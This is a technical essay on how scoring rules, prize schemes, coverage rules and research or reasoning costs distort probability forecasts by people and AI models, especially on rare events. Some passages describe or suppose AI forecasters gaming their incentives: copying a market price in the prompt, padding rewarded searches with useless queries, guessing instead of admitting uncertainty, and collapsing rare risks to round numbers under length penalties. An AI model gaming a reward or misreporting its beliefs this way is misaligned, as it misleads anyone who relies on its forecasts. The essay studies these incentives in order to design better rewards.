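A platform that ranks forecasters by their average Brier score gives them a reason to avoid hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average of p(1 − p), where p is below 50%, should answer only when the event's probability is below p or above 1 − p. With an average of 0.16, for example, it should skip everything between 20% and 80%, even if it knows the exact probability. A fixed reward of −0.16 for abstaining would lead it to skip the same range, because in both cases it should answer only when it expects a Brier score below 0.16. If it does answer, any report between 40% and 60% will worsen its average whichever way the question resolves.

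Skipping hard questions also improves a forecaster's average Brier score, which makes more questions worth skipping. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and it starts by answering everything. Its average score is 0.167, so it would do better to answer only when its probability is below 21% or above 79%. That lowers the average to 0.091 and moves the cut-offs to 10% and 90%. Another round moves them to 5% and 95%. If nothing limits this process, the forecaster ends up answering only the question it is surest about.

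Comparing each forecast with the crowd's removes the reward for easy questions, but if the differences are averaged, forecasters who protect their averages will leave small errors in small probabilities alone. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows that it cannot happen. Reporting 0% would beat the crowd's Brier score by 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen, who give half this figure, observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by more than 0.05 per question, so this perfect correction would lower a good forecaster's average.

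Adding up the differences instead of averaging them solves this, since any expected improvement then raises the total. But it can reward forecasters who add no information. Some platforms measure each forecaster against the average score of the others, and the average of several forecasts always scores at least as well as those forecasts do on average. Under the Brier score, the difference is the variance of the forecasts, whatever the outcome. If three people report 30%, 50% and 70%, someone who copies their average of 50% is sure to gain 0.027. If they report 1%, 3% and 8%, copying the average of 4% gains 0.0009.

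Sempere and Lawsen conclude that forecasters should copy the crowd rather than skip a question they know nothing about. One of the two, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by thoughtless copying under the points system of the time. Copied forecasts raise coverage without adding information. Sempere and Lawsen also warn that people who copy rarely return to update, so the crowd's forecast reacts more slowly to news.

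### Metaculus: peer scores and squared prizes

Metaculus replaced that points system in late 2023, and its tournaments have used peer scores since March 2024. The *Scores FAQ* defines a peer score as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each other forecaster's log score on the question. The peer scores on any question add up to zero, and a skipped question counts as zero.

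A forecaster that trusts its own belief and reports it honestly never expects a negative peer score. The peer score is 100 times the average difference between its log score and each rival's, and under its own belief the expected value of each difference is at least zero. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability of an event is 1% and its three rivals report 0.5%, 2% and 5%. It scores about +1.5 if the event does not happen and −54 if it does, for an expected score of about +1.0.

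So skipping makes sense only if answering has a cost or if the other forecasters know more. Even a well-calibrated forecaster can lose to better-informed rivals. Suppose its belief is 2.1% on each of many questions, while its rivals can tell that a tenth of them have a 20% chance and the rest a 0.1% chance. The forecaster's 2.1% is the right average, but it loses about 4.4 points per question to those rivals. If it could see their forecasts, it should adopt them instead of skipping. Metaculus hides the community forecast for the first part of many tournament questions to prevent copying, and during that period a forecaster who suspects that others know more may do best to skip.

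A cost of answering affects small probabilities much as in the 1,000-question example. If all the other forecasters report 1%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5% expects a peer score of 0.15, and one who believes it is 5.5% expects 5.0. At any cost between these two scores, a forecaster would skip the 900 low forecasts and submit the 100 high ones.

Metaculus divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, and pays nothing to those with negative totals. Because of the squaring, one extra point earns a forecaster with 1,000 points about ten times as much prize money as it earns one with 100, so the higher-scoring forecaster has reason to answer questions that the other would skip.

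Squaring totals also rewards risk, because totals of 0 and 200 together earn more prize money than two totals of 100. The effect on reports depends on the forecaster's total. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is 5%, all the other forecasters report 10%, and rivals' totals stay fixed. If the forecaster already has 1,000 points from other questions, it maximizes its expected prize by reporting 4.6%. If it has 300 points, its best report is 0.1%, the lowest that Metaculus accepts. If the event then happens, the forecaster's total falls below zero, and it receives no prize rather than a negative one.

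Metaculus acknowledges that forecasters with totals near zero might win "a tiny bit of money" by making their forecasts more extreme, and advises them to ignore this opportunity. In the example with 300 points, reporting 0.1% raises the expected prize by only 0.3%, but it gives anyone who uses the forecast a probability that is one-fiftieth of what the forecaster believes.

The bots that do best on Metaculus often err in the other direction. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of results from Metaculus's bot contests, reports that in a fall 2025 survey of bots, the practice most strongly correlated with better results among winners was setting a maximum and a minimum for the reported probability (r = 0.48, p = 0.005). This correlation doesn't prove that the limits caused the better results, but that is plausible because the log score heavily penalizes near-zero reports when the event happens.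 The limits also keep a bot from distinguishing among rare events. With a minimum of 2%, it reports 2% for both a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk.

### ForecastBench: coverage and difficulty

According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, a model needs 95% coverage to appear on the benchmark's leaderboard, and the benchmark fills in each missing forecast with 50%.

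Under these rules, an honest forecaster gains nothing by skipping a question, just as when skipping earns a fixed reward of −0.25. Skipping hurts a forecaster's score most on questions about rare events. If a model skips 25 of the 500 questions in a round, all about events with a 1% chance of happening, its average Brier score worsens by about 0.012. For comparison, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a gap of 0.020 between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in its 2025 results. A few software failures on easy questions could therefore lower a model's rank by several places.

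The fills make the data less useful for other purposes. If the true average probability over a set of questions is 1%, replacing a random 5% of the forecasts with 50% raises the average to 3.45%. Anyone who wants to estimate overall risk from the benchmark's data should remove the fills first.

Requiring near-complete coverage works within a round, but models released in different years answer different questions. Bastani and colleagues explain that the benchmark first ranked forecasters by plain Brier scores, which stopped working once forecasters no longer answered the same questions. The benchmark now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, this estimate is the Brier score of the market's forecast. For questions generated from data series, such as inflation figures, a statistical model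 jointly estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill. The benchmark subtracts the same amount whether a model answers or takes the 50% fill, so the adjustment gives models no reason to skip.

The comparison becomes less certain as the overlap shrinks. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so their relative positions depended entirely on other models that linked the two sets. The adjustment also leaves some advantage to forecasters with a favourable set of questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market on questions where the market was least certain. Performance relative to the market differed by 0.035 in Brier units between the most and least certain questions, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Correcting for the mix of questions moved the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

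Coverage rules also cannot close the gap left by questions that have not yet resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that these are disproportionately short-term or generated from data. Even if a model answers all 500 questions, its score may mostly reflect how well it predicts a few weeks ahead.

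ForecastBench could have filled gaps with the market price, as in the baseline row of the table above. Sempere and Lawsen suggest something similar for human platforms, where a person who has not answered would be counted as having given the crowd's median forecast. The filled numbers would then be sensible probabilities, and nobody would need to copy the crowd by hand. On ForecastBench, however, this would reward forecasters for not answering, because most entries would have improved their market scores by leaving every market question blank. Dominus tested 527 entries on market questions and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, while none scored significantly better after correcting for the number of tests.

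The tournament version of the benchmark includes a market price in the prompt, so a model can get nearly the same result by copying that price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A model that copies the price has full coverage but contributes almost nothing of its own on these questions. The price in the prompt is ten days old, so copying it scores slightly worse than the price used to measure difficulty. Dominus suggests that the leaderboard show the score a model would get by only copying the price, which was 70.93 on the benchmark's 100-point scale in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher.

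### The dispute over the Brier Index

That 100-point scale is the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute made ForecastBench's main measure in March 2026. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

(1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%.

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. The index was introduced because few readers can tell what a Brier score of 0.086 means.

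The announcement at first described the index as strictly proper because a better Brier score always means a better index. Readers objected that this does not follow. With a single question, the square root cancels the square and leaves the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is not a proper score. The Forecasting Research Institute published a correction.

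The correction offers two defences. First, the benchmark averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the index ranks forecasters exactly as the average Brier score does. Second, the incentive to misreport fades as the number of questions grows. Kučinskas and colleagues calculate that with only ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance of "yes", the expected index is highest when the forecaster reports a probability very close to 70%.

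The incentive fades much more slowly for rare events. With 100 independent questions that each have a 1% chance, reporting 0% on all of them gives an expected index of 92.3, while reporting the honest 1% gives 91.9. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 events happens, and in that case the square root of the average Brier score equals the reported probability, so lowering the report lowers the square root by the same amount. Even with 500 such questions, the best single probability to report on all of them is about 0.84%.

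This doesn't undermine the index on ForecastBench, where uncertain questions contribute most of the average Brier score. With hundreds of these questions, the average varies little relative to its size, and a square root is almost linear over a narrow range. The index would cause problems if a benchmark of only rare events used it to reward forecasters, or if a developer used the index of each answer as a training reward. Both can avoid this by using the Brier score as the reward and converting only the published average to the index.

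The index also moves when the set of questions changes. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts and their score relative to the market stayed the same. The benchmark turns a relative score back into an index by adding the average difficulty of its market questions, and that average had risen by 37%.

### Prizes for first place

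Many contests reward only the highest-ranked forecasters, which can make honest reporting a losing strategy. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) note that forecasters can often raise their chance of winning a single prize by reporting extreme probabilities, and that a perfect forecaster can have no chance of winning. Suppose a contest has only one question, about an event with a 1% chance of happening. If a perfect forecaster reports 1%, one rival reports 0% and another reports 100%, one of the rivals will always be exactly right and beat the perfect forecaster.

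*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simple competition between two strategic forecasters on one event. One knows the event's true probability, and the other knows only that this probability is as likely to be above 50% as below it. In equilibrium, the informed forecaster reports 0% for any probability below 50%, and the uninformed one picks 0% or 100% at random. When the true probability is 1%, the informed forecaster wins 74.5% of the time, but neither forecaster ever reports a small probability other than zero.

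Longer contests reduce the reward for exaggerating. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing with 30 others on five questions about continuous quantities. Honest reports put it in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of the five forecasts raised this to 17.3%. In contests longer than roughly ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less. They also simulated contests of ten yes/no questions, in which some skilled forecasters randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%. These forecasters reached the top five more often than equally skilled honest ones.

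They chose that question because moving a forecast from 50% to 0% either improves the Brier score by 0.25 or worsens it by 0.75, which is enough to change a ranking, whereas moving one from 1% to 0% improves it by at most 0.0001. A forecaster who needs luck to win under the Brier score therefore gains little from rounding small probabilities down. Betting that a rare event will happen gives a much larger lead if it does.

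Monroe and colleagues prove that a forecaster with a large lead may misreport even as the number of questions grows. Suppose it knows that each of 32 events has a 10% chance, while all its rivals report 50% for each. An honest report of 10% wins if fewer than 30% of the events happen. Reporting 30% brings the forecaster closer to its rivals, so it wins as long as fewer than 40% happen. The leader gives up some of its expected score to make losing less likely.

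The benefit is again very small compared with the change in the report, since hedging in this example triples the reported probability but raises the leader's chance of winning only from 99.92% to just under 100%. The direction of the distortion therefore depends on the forecaster's position: those behind exaggerate, while a clear leader moves its reports towards those of its rivals, which inflates small probabilities when the rivals are badly informed. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will report probabilities close to their beliefs when each has a real chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other's reports. These conditions become harder to meet as questions accumulate and the better forecaster pulls ahead.

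Contest organizers can restore honest reporting by giving each forecaster a chance of winning the prize that depends on their score, as with risk-averse forecasters, instead of awarding it to whoever ranks first. Witkowski and colleagues propose a selection method that keeps truthful reporting optimal, and they prove that its chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Sempere and Lawsen recommend giving out lottery tickets based on score, but they note that people who care more about being named the winner than about the money will still have a reason to exaggerate.

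An AI forecaster trained on its average score has no such incentive. Developers can reintroduce it through selection, for instance by training twenty versions of a model and releasing the one that ranks first on a short test. This favours versions with erratic forecasts, since one of them is likely to get lucky.

### Profits from trading

Some developers also judge forecasters by the money their forecasts would have made in prediction markets. Turtel and colleagues had each model buy one share on each of 1,265 Polymarket questions, "Yes" if the model's probability was above the market price and "No" if it was below. Their best-performing model, which averages seven forecasts per question, made $52 on shares costing $433, while OpenAI's o1 made $39.

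That model was less accurate than the market it profited from, with a Brier score of 0.190 against the market's 0.151. A less accurate model can still profit because a bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the market price. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied and returned about 20%. The model's bets did no better than chance where the market was highly confident. The overall profit is therefore good evidence of skill on uncertain questions but no evidence of skill on rare events.

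We would learn little about the size of small probabilities even from a very large sample of such bets. If the market price is 5%, a model that reports 3% and a model that reports 0.01% both buy one "No" share for 96 cents, including the fee. They make the same profit or loss, although their estimates differ by a factor of 300.

Traders who bet only when they expect enough profit add a selection effect. One rule that Turtel and colleagues tested stops betting when the expected profit per share falls below the model's calibration error, which was 0.062 (6.2 cents) for the best model. The rule kept almost all the profit and avoided the weakest bets. But when "Yes" is priced at 5%, a "No" share can earn at most 4 cents after the fee, so the model never buys "No" at that price, however low its forecast. It can still buy "Yes". At low prices, the trading record therefore contains only cases where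 the model's forecast was above the market price.

The forecaster with 1,000 questions would leave the same kind of record. With a market price of 1% and a fee of one cent, a "Yes" share costs two cents. The forecaster buys one on each of the 100 questions where its probability is 5.5%, spending $2.00 for an expected payout of $5.50, an expected return of 175%. On the other 900 questions, its probability is half the market price, but a "No" share costs a full dollar, which is the most it can pay out, so the forecaster places no bets.

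## Research and compute costs

Unlike a flat charge per forecast, the costs of searches, reasoning and repeated attempts arise before the forecaster has formed its belief. A forecaster that does less of this work to save money can therefore form a different belief and honestly report a different probability.

Suppose the forecaster currently believes p, and one more search would give it a new belief P that it cannot predict. Under a proper score, the search is worth the expected increase in G, the expected score of a truthful report:

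E[G(P)] − G(p).

Under the Brier reward, G(p) = p² − p. The average of P equals p, because a forecaster that expected new evidence to raise its belief should have raised it already. The linear terms therefore cancel, and the search is worth

E[P²] − p² = Var(P),

the variance of the belief it will produce. In the earlier example, where a search moves 20% to either 0% or 40%, the variance is 0.04. The forecaster should search when the variance exceeds the price of the search, and otherwise stop and report.

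This rule stops too early when one step only prepares for another. Finding the right company filing might cost 0.001 and provide no information until the forecaster reads it, which costs another 0.0005. If reading it is worth 0.0017, the two steps together are worth taking, but a forecaster that considers only the next step won't search for the filing.

### Why research stops first on rare events

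Suppose the evidence so far gives a company a 1.95% chance of bankruptcy. One time in twenty, further research reveals unpaid bills and raises the probability to 20%. Otherwise it lowers the probability to 1%. For comparison, research in a second case is equally likely to raise a 50% probability to 68% or lower it to 32%.

| Research | Value under the Brier score | Value under the log score (nats) |
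|---|---|---|
| 1.95% moves to 20% or 1% | 0.0017 | 0.018 |
| 50% moves to 68% or 32% | 0.0324 | 0.066 |

Research on the uncertain question is worth 19 times as much as research on the rare event under the Brier score, and about 4 times as much under the log score. If research deducts 0.005 from a Brier reward, a forecaster would research only the uncertain question. If it deducts a comparable 0.01 nats from a log reward, a forecaster would research both, but at 0.02 nats it would research only the uncertain question.

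Even learning the outcome for certain improves a forecaster's expected score only slightly when the event is rare. If the forecaster believes the event has a 1% chance, knowing the outcome would lower its expected Brier score by only 0.0099, where lower scores are better.

If the forecaster skips the research on 1,000 such companies, it reports 1.95% for each of them, and 19 or 20 go bankrupt. Its reports are honest and well calibrated, but research would have shown that 50 of the companies each had a 20% chance of bankruptcy. About ten of the bankruptcies occur among those 50, for which the forecaster also reported 1.95%.

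The research could be worth far more to someone who uses the forecasts than to the forecaster. Suppose a lender can prevent a $1 million loss by spending $50,000, which makes sense when the chance of bankruptcy is above 5%. If the forecaster reports 1.95% for every company, the lender never spends the money and loses an average of $19,500 per company. If the forecaster does the research, the lender protects itself against the 50 risky companies, and its average cost falls to $12,000.

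A developer can compensate for this by multiplying the whole score on such questions by a constant fixed before the model answers. Multiplying by ten raises the value of the research to 0.017 without changing which probability is best to report.

### Scores that encourage costly learning

The shape of the score also affects how much research is worthwhile. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) considers a forecaster that can report its initial belief for free or pay for a signal and report its updated belief. The designer knows only a set of ways the signal might behave, and chooses the proper score that maximizes the signal's value in the worst of these cases. Multiplying any score by a large number would make every signal more valuable, so Chen and Yu require the expected payment for a truthful report to stay between 0 and 1.

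If the designer knows exactly how the signal behaves, the best curve G for a yes/no question is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the initial belief. The table applies Chen and Yu's scale to the two research examples.

| Score | Value of research at 1.95% | Value of research at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| V-shaped, lowest at the initial belief | 0.472 | 0.360 |
| Log | 0.026 | 0.096 |
| Brier | 0.007 | 0.130 |

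The V-shaped score is in effect a bet on whether the new belief is above or below the old one. In the bankruptcy example, a forecaster that reports less than 1.95% gains 1 if the company survives and loses about 50 if it fails. A forecaster that reports more than 1.95% gains 1 if the company fails and loses 0.02 if it survives. Reporting 3% places the same bet as reporting 20%, so a forecaster that believes one has no reason to report it rather than the other. Adding a small multiple of the Brier score gives the forecaster a reason to report the probability it believes.

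Occasional losses of 50 would make training erratic. Chen and Yu describe related work by Hartline and colleagues, who limit each payment rather than the expected payment and also arrive at a V. If payments can vary by at most one point, as under the Brier score, a V makes the bankruptcy research worth 0.0092, about five times its value under the Brier score. But the designer must know the initial belief to centre the V on it. A V centred on 50% gives this research no value, because 1%, 1.95% and 20% all lie on the same straight arm of the V.

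The best score for a forecaster that can keep learning in small steps depends on how it learns. Chen and Yu prove that the Brier score is optimal among smooth scores when the designer knows only that each step changes the belief slightly. The log score is optimal when the forecaster learns from repeated yes/no observations, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias.

A forecaster estimating a small probability may stop gathering evidence sooner under the Brier score than under the log score. Suppose a forecaster is estimating how often a coin lands heads. It initially considers every bias equally likely, and decides after each toss whether to make another. Each toss carries a penalty of 0.00001 under the Brier score or 0.00002 nats under the log score. If half the tosses land heads, the forecaster stops after about 156 tosses under either score. If none do, it stops after 44 tosses under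 the Brier score and 137 under the log score. A coin that lands heads 5% of the time has about a one in ten chance of showing no heads in 44 tosses, and about a one in 1,100 chance of showing none in 137.

In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) analyzes a similar forecaster, which starts with no information about a coin and pays for samples one at a time. The designer weighs accuracy against payment instead of capping the payment. Neyman compares scores by an "incentivization index" and derives different optimal scores for different measures of error. A developer therefore has to decide how much the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters before choosing the score that best encourages precision.

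Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, ask whether scoring one final report is enough to keep a forecaster searching for as long as possible, or whether payments should also depend on when it reports what it finds. In their model, the forecaster decides privately in each period whether to pay for a search, which may or may not turn up evidence. Scoring one final report is enough if any of these conditions holds:

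- The belief stays constant while searches find nothing.
- Any evidence found reveals the outcome completely.
- Any evidence found always moves the belief in the same direction.

The search for unpaid bills meets the last condition, since finding a bill raises the probability of bankruptcy and finding nothing gradually lowers it. If evidence can point either way without settling the question, payments that depend on timing can sometimes motivate more searching.

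A developer can require an AI forecaster to do a minimum amount of research on every question, since its searches are logged. Rewarding each search would be riskier, because the model could earn the reward with useless queries.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

Ye and colleagues also give a formula for the two gaps they measured, the information gap left by missing evidence and the reporting gap left by misreading it. Let q be the probability supported by all the articles available on the forecast date, h the probability supported by the articles the model found, and r its report. For a yes/no question, the expected Brier loss, beyond what a report of q would have incurred, is

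E[(q − h)²] + E[(h − r)²].

The first term is the information gap, and the second is the reporting gap. In the bankruptcy example, q is 20% or 1% and h is 1.95%. An honest report made without the research has an information gap of 0.0017 and no reporting gap. Reporting 0% instead adds a reporting gap of 0.0004, so skipping the research worsens the Brier score more than four times as much as rounding the risk down to zero.

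In the article swap described earlier, most of the improvement in Ye and colleagues' trained model, AlphaBet, came from reporting better probabilities. Evidence mattered more than this result suggests, since giving the same models the untrained model's articles instead of none improved their scores by 0.10 to 0.12. The untrained model was already finding most of the useful evidence, so training had less to add.

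AlphaBet's reward does not penalize searches or tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. A model can start searching less even without such a penalty. Ye and colleagues tested a version of the same base model trained by Chandak and colleagues' method, which supplies the articles during training. This version made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score was worse than the untrained model's on one benchmark (0.765 against 0.731) and better on another (0.583 against 0.612), with overlapping confidence intervals on both.

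For stronger models, missing evidence seems to be the larger problem. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions, every two days while the questions were open, and later gave the saved results to four models. The models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market price but had only about half its resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. Too little research produces this pattern, as in the example of reporting 1.95% for all 1,000 companies.

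Tao and colleagues examined the cases where a model's Brier score was more than 0.1 worse than the market's. A judge model given the outcomes attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models lacked as to information they had misread. For one album, every search service returned sales projections of at most 46,000 copies, while the market price implied a 99% chance that sales would exceed 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. The judge's labels are less reliable than Ye and colleagues' controlled swap. Tao and colleagues also excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90%, so their result does not show how much evidence models lack on rare events.

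### What a larger search budget buys

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a Brier score of 0.1230 on ForecastBench without search. Three queries written in advance improved it to 0.1174, and letting the model choose each query after reading earlier results improved it to 0.1140. On 64 live markets that soon closed, search improved the score much more, from 0.361 to 0.100. A total search penalty of 0.01 Brier points per question would therefore outweigh the average benefit on ForecastBench but hardly matter on the live markets.

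*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed three months of news to models that could search only the articles published up to that point in the replay. GPT-5.5 was twice as accurate when it could search freely on the day before each question resolved as when it was limited to a single query using the question's title.

More searches do not always produce better evidence. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), Cao, Du and colleagues tested a model on 37 events. When the model chose a statistical method first and then searched for the inputs it needed, it made 11.7 searches per question and its initial probabilities had a Brier score of 0.0802. When it searched before choosing the method, it made 23.9 searches per question and had a worse score, 0.0882. The variety of sources may matter more than the number of searches. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that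 winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average and the others 1.0, although better developers may have both added sources and built better bots.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning can help a model work out what probability its articles support, but it doesn't add new articles. Cutting reasoning short therefore mainly risks a gap between the probability the model reports and the one its articles support. If the model also uses reasoning to plan its searches, it may find worse articles too.

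Ye and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low and high reasoning effort with the same tools and the same limit on tool use. High effort improved its Brier score from 0.656 to 0.624 on one benchmark and from 0.564 to 0.497 on another, though the confidence intervals overlap. Goel and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 at five levels of effort. Its accuracy rose with effort up to the second-highest level, then stopped improving. The model also used many more tools at that level than at lower ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

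The benefit of more effort also depends on how the developer organizes the work. Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 Polymarket questions. An ordinary search agent did much worse at low effort, while the performance of an agent that had to calculate a starting probability and then adjust it for each piece of evidence stayed fairly stable.

In related tasks, longer reasoning sometimes has no effect on performance or makes it worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no consistent relationship between reasoning effort and either error or log loss across nine reasoning models. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it classified climate statements. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at 24,576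 tokens.

A budget that is too small can also prevent a model from answering. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave invalid responses 88.8% of the time at low effort because it used all 2,000 of its tokens on reasoning before it could answer. This never happened at high effort. *CastWorld* (2026) gave agents 6, 12 or 30 rounds to forecast time series, and the shorter limits also led to missing forecasts. If hard questions take longer, a token limit excludes them from the recorded forecasts, much as a reward for abstaining does.

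The rule for handling a timeout can also change the reported probability. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent up to ten steps and lets it submit a forecast earlier. The system restricts submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%, and forecasts made at the step limit to between 5% and 95%. A 1% estimate therefore becomes 2% if the agent submits it before the limit and 5% if it does not.

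### Repeated samples

A model often gives different probabilities when it answers the same question several times. If the answers are independent and have variance σ², this variation adds σ² to the expected Brier loss, and averaging n answers reduces the added loss to σ²/n. Averaging five answers therefore removes 80% of the added loss, and averaging fifteen removes 93%. This fits the results of Alur and colleagues, who found a large improvement between one and five samples and a modest one between five and fifteen.

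In one study's main comparison, averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, which implies that individual forecasts typically varied by about 7 percentage points. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a larger improvement from ten samples, from 0.1517 to 0.1417. Averaging also made the forecasts more coherent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1, and averaging reduced the squared error in that sum by 76%.

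A uniform price per sample again favours uncertain questions. Going from n samples to n + 1 is worth σ²/[n(n + 1)], where σ is the standard deviation of the forecaster's answers. At a price of 0.0001 per sample, a forecaster should take seven samples if σ is 7 percentage points. It should take only one if σ is one point, as it might be for a rare event, even though one point could be the difference between 1% and 2%.

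When each sample includes its own research, the final forecast also depends on how the samples are combined. Suppose one of ten attempts finds the unpaid bills and reports 20%, while the other nine report 1%. The median is 1% and the mean is 2.9%, but the combined evidence supports 20%. Alur and colleagues found that a model asked to read all the forecasts and choose a final number did worse than the mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor that searched further to resolve disagreements did better than the mean. In preliminary tests, however, Murphy found that a similar method did worse than averaging.

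### Penalties for length

Developers often train reasoning models to write less. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a standard reward that gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer 1 minus a penalty for each token. According to the paper, adding such a penalty often worsens performance. More selective penalties can avoid this. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) mainly penalizes steps that contribute little to the correct answer, and reports 64.3% less reasoning with a 5.7% gain in accuracy. But accuracy doesn't measure whether a forecaster still distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, since both count as the answer "no".

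A forecaster's reward could instead be the Brier reward minus a fixed penalty per token, whatever the outcome. Once the model has finished reasoning, it still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its belief, but the penalty affects how much reasoning is worthwhile. At 0.000001 per token, correcting a report from 1% to 0.1% justifies at most 81 tokens of reasoning, while correcting one from 50% to 59% justifies up to 8,100. A model trained this way could learn to give a familiar round number for every rare event.

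Penalizing length only when the answer is correct, as the standard reward does, can also distort the reported probability. Suppose a forecast counts as correct if it is on the right side of 50%, and the length penalty is 0.05. A forecaster that believes the probability is 45% scores better by reporting just over 50%. This adds 0.0025 to its expected squared error but lowers its expected penalty by 0.005, because the forecast is less likely to be correct. Small probabilities are not distorted this way, since moving them past 50% would increase the expected squared error by far more than the penalty.

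There seems to be no controlled experiment that trains the same event forecaster with and without a length penalty and compares the probabilities it reports. Research on stated confidence in other tasks gives conflicting hints:

- *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), which set reasoning budgets through the prompt, argues that longer reasoning inflates confidence.
- *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models more cautious and better calibrated on tasks with several correct solutions.
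- *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence and lower accuracy, perhaps because harder questions cause all three.

An experiment would also need to track length in the version without a penalty, because the choice of proper score alone can change it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found a sevenfold difference in training tokens between rewards.

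*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested priced searches in question answering, giving models a budget of $10,000 for 500 questions and varying the stated price of a search from zero to the entire budget. The same design with forecasting questions could test whether models stop researching rare events first when the price rises, as the variance formula predicts.

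## Training a model to say "I don't know"

Research and computing costs reduce a forecaster's coverage only as a side effect. A developer can also reward silence on purpose, so that a model says "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong. The usual reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's best answer has probability q of being correct, answering earns on average

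q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Answering beats silence when this is positive, which means when

q > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. Many papers call it Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970. The developer can set a threshold of t by making the penalty for a wrong answer t/(1 − t), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0 has the same effect, because subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t).

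### The case for penalizing wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make up plausible answers partly because most tests set λ at zero. The threshold is then also zero, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know".

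One proposal is to add penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks and state the penalty in each question. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. If the penalty isn't stated, no single model can be best under every penalty, because a cautious model loses points when errors aren't penalized and a bold one loses points when they are penalized heavily. Stating the penalty also lets a tester check the model without asking it for a probability, by comparing its accuracy across the confidence thresholds that the penalties imply.

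The journal version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tries this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. The researchers compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The remedy reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would discourage it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score of every model at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

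Without the remedy, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero they would have gotten by never answering. The study supports the claim that scoring rules affect which techniques developers adopt. It does not test whether training a model on such a rule makes the model follow it.

### What an answer reveals

Even a model that follows the rule perfectly reveals very little about its belief. If λ is 9, the model's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether q is above or below 90%. A correct answer earns 1 point whether q is 91% or 99.99%, so the reward gives the model no reason to distinguish between the two.

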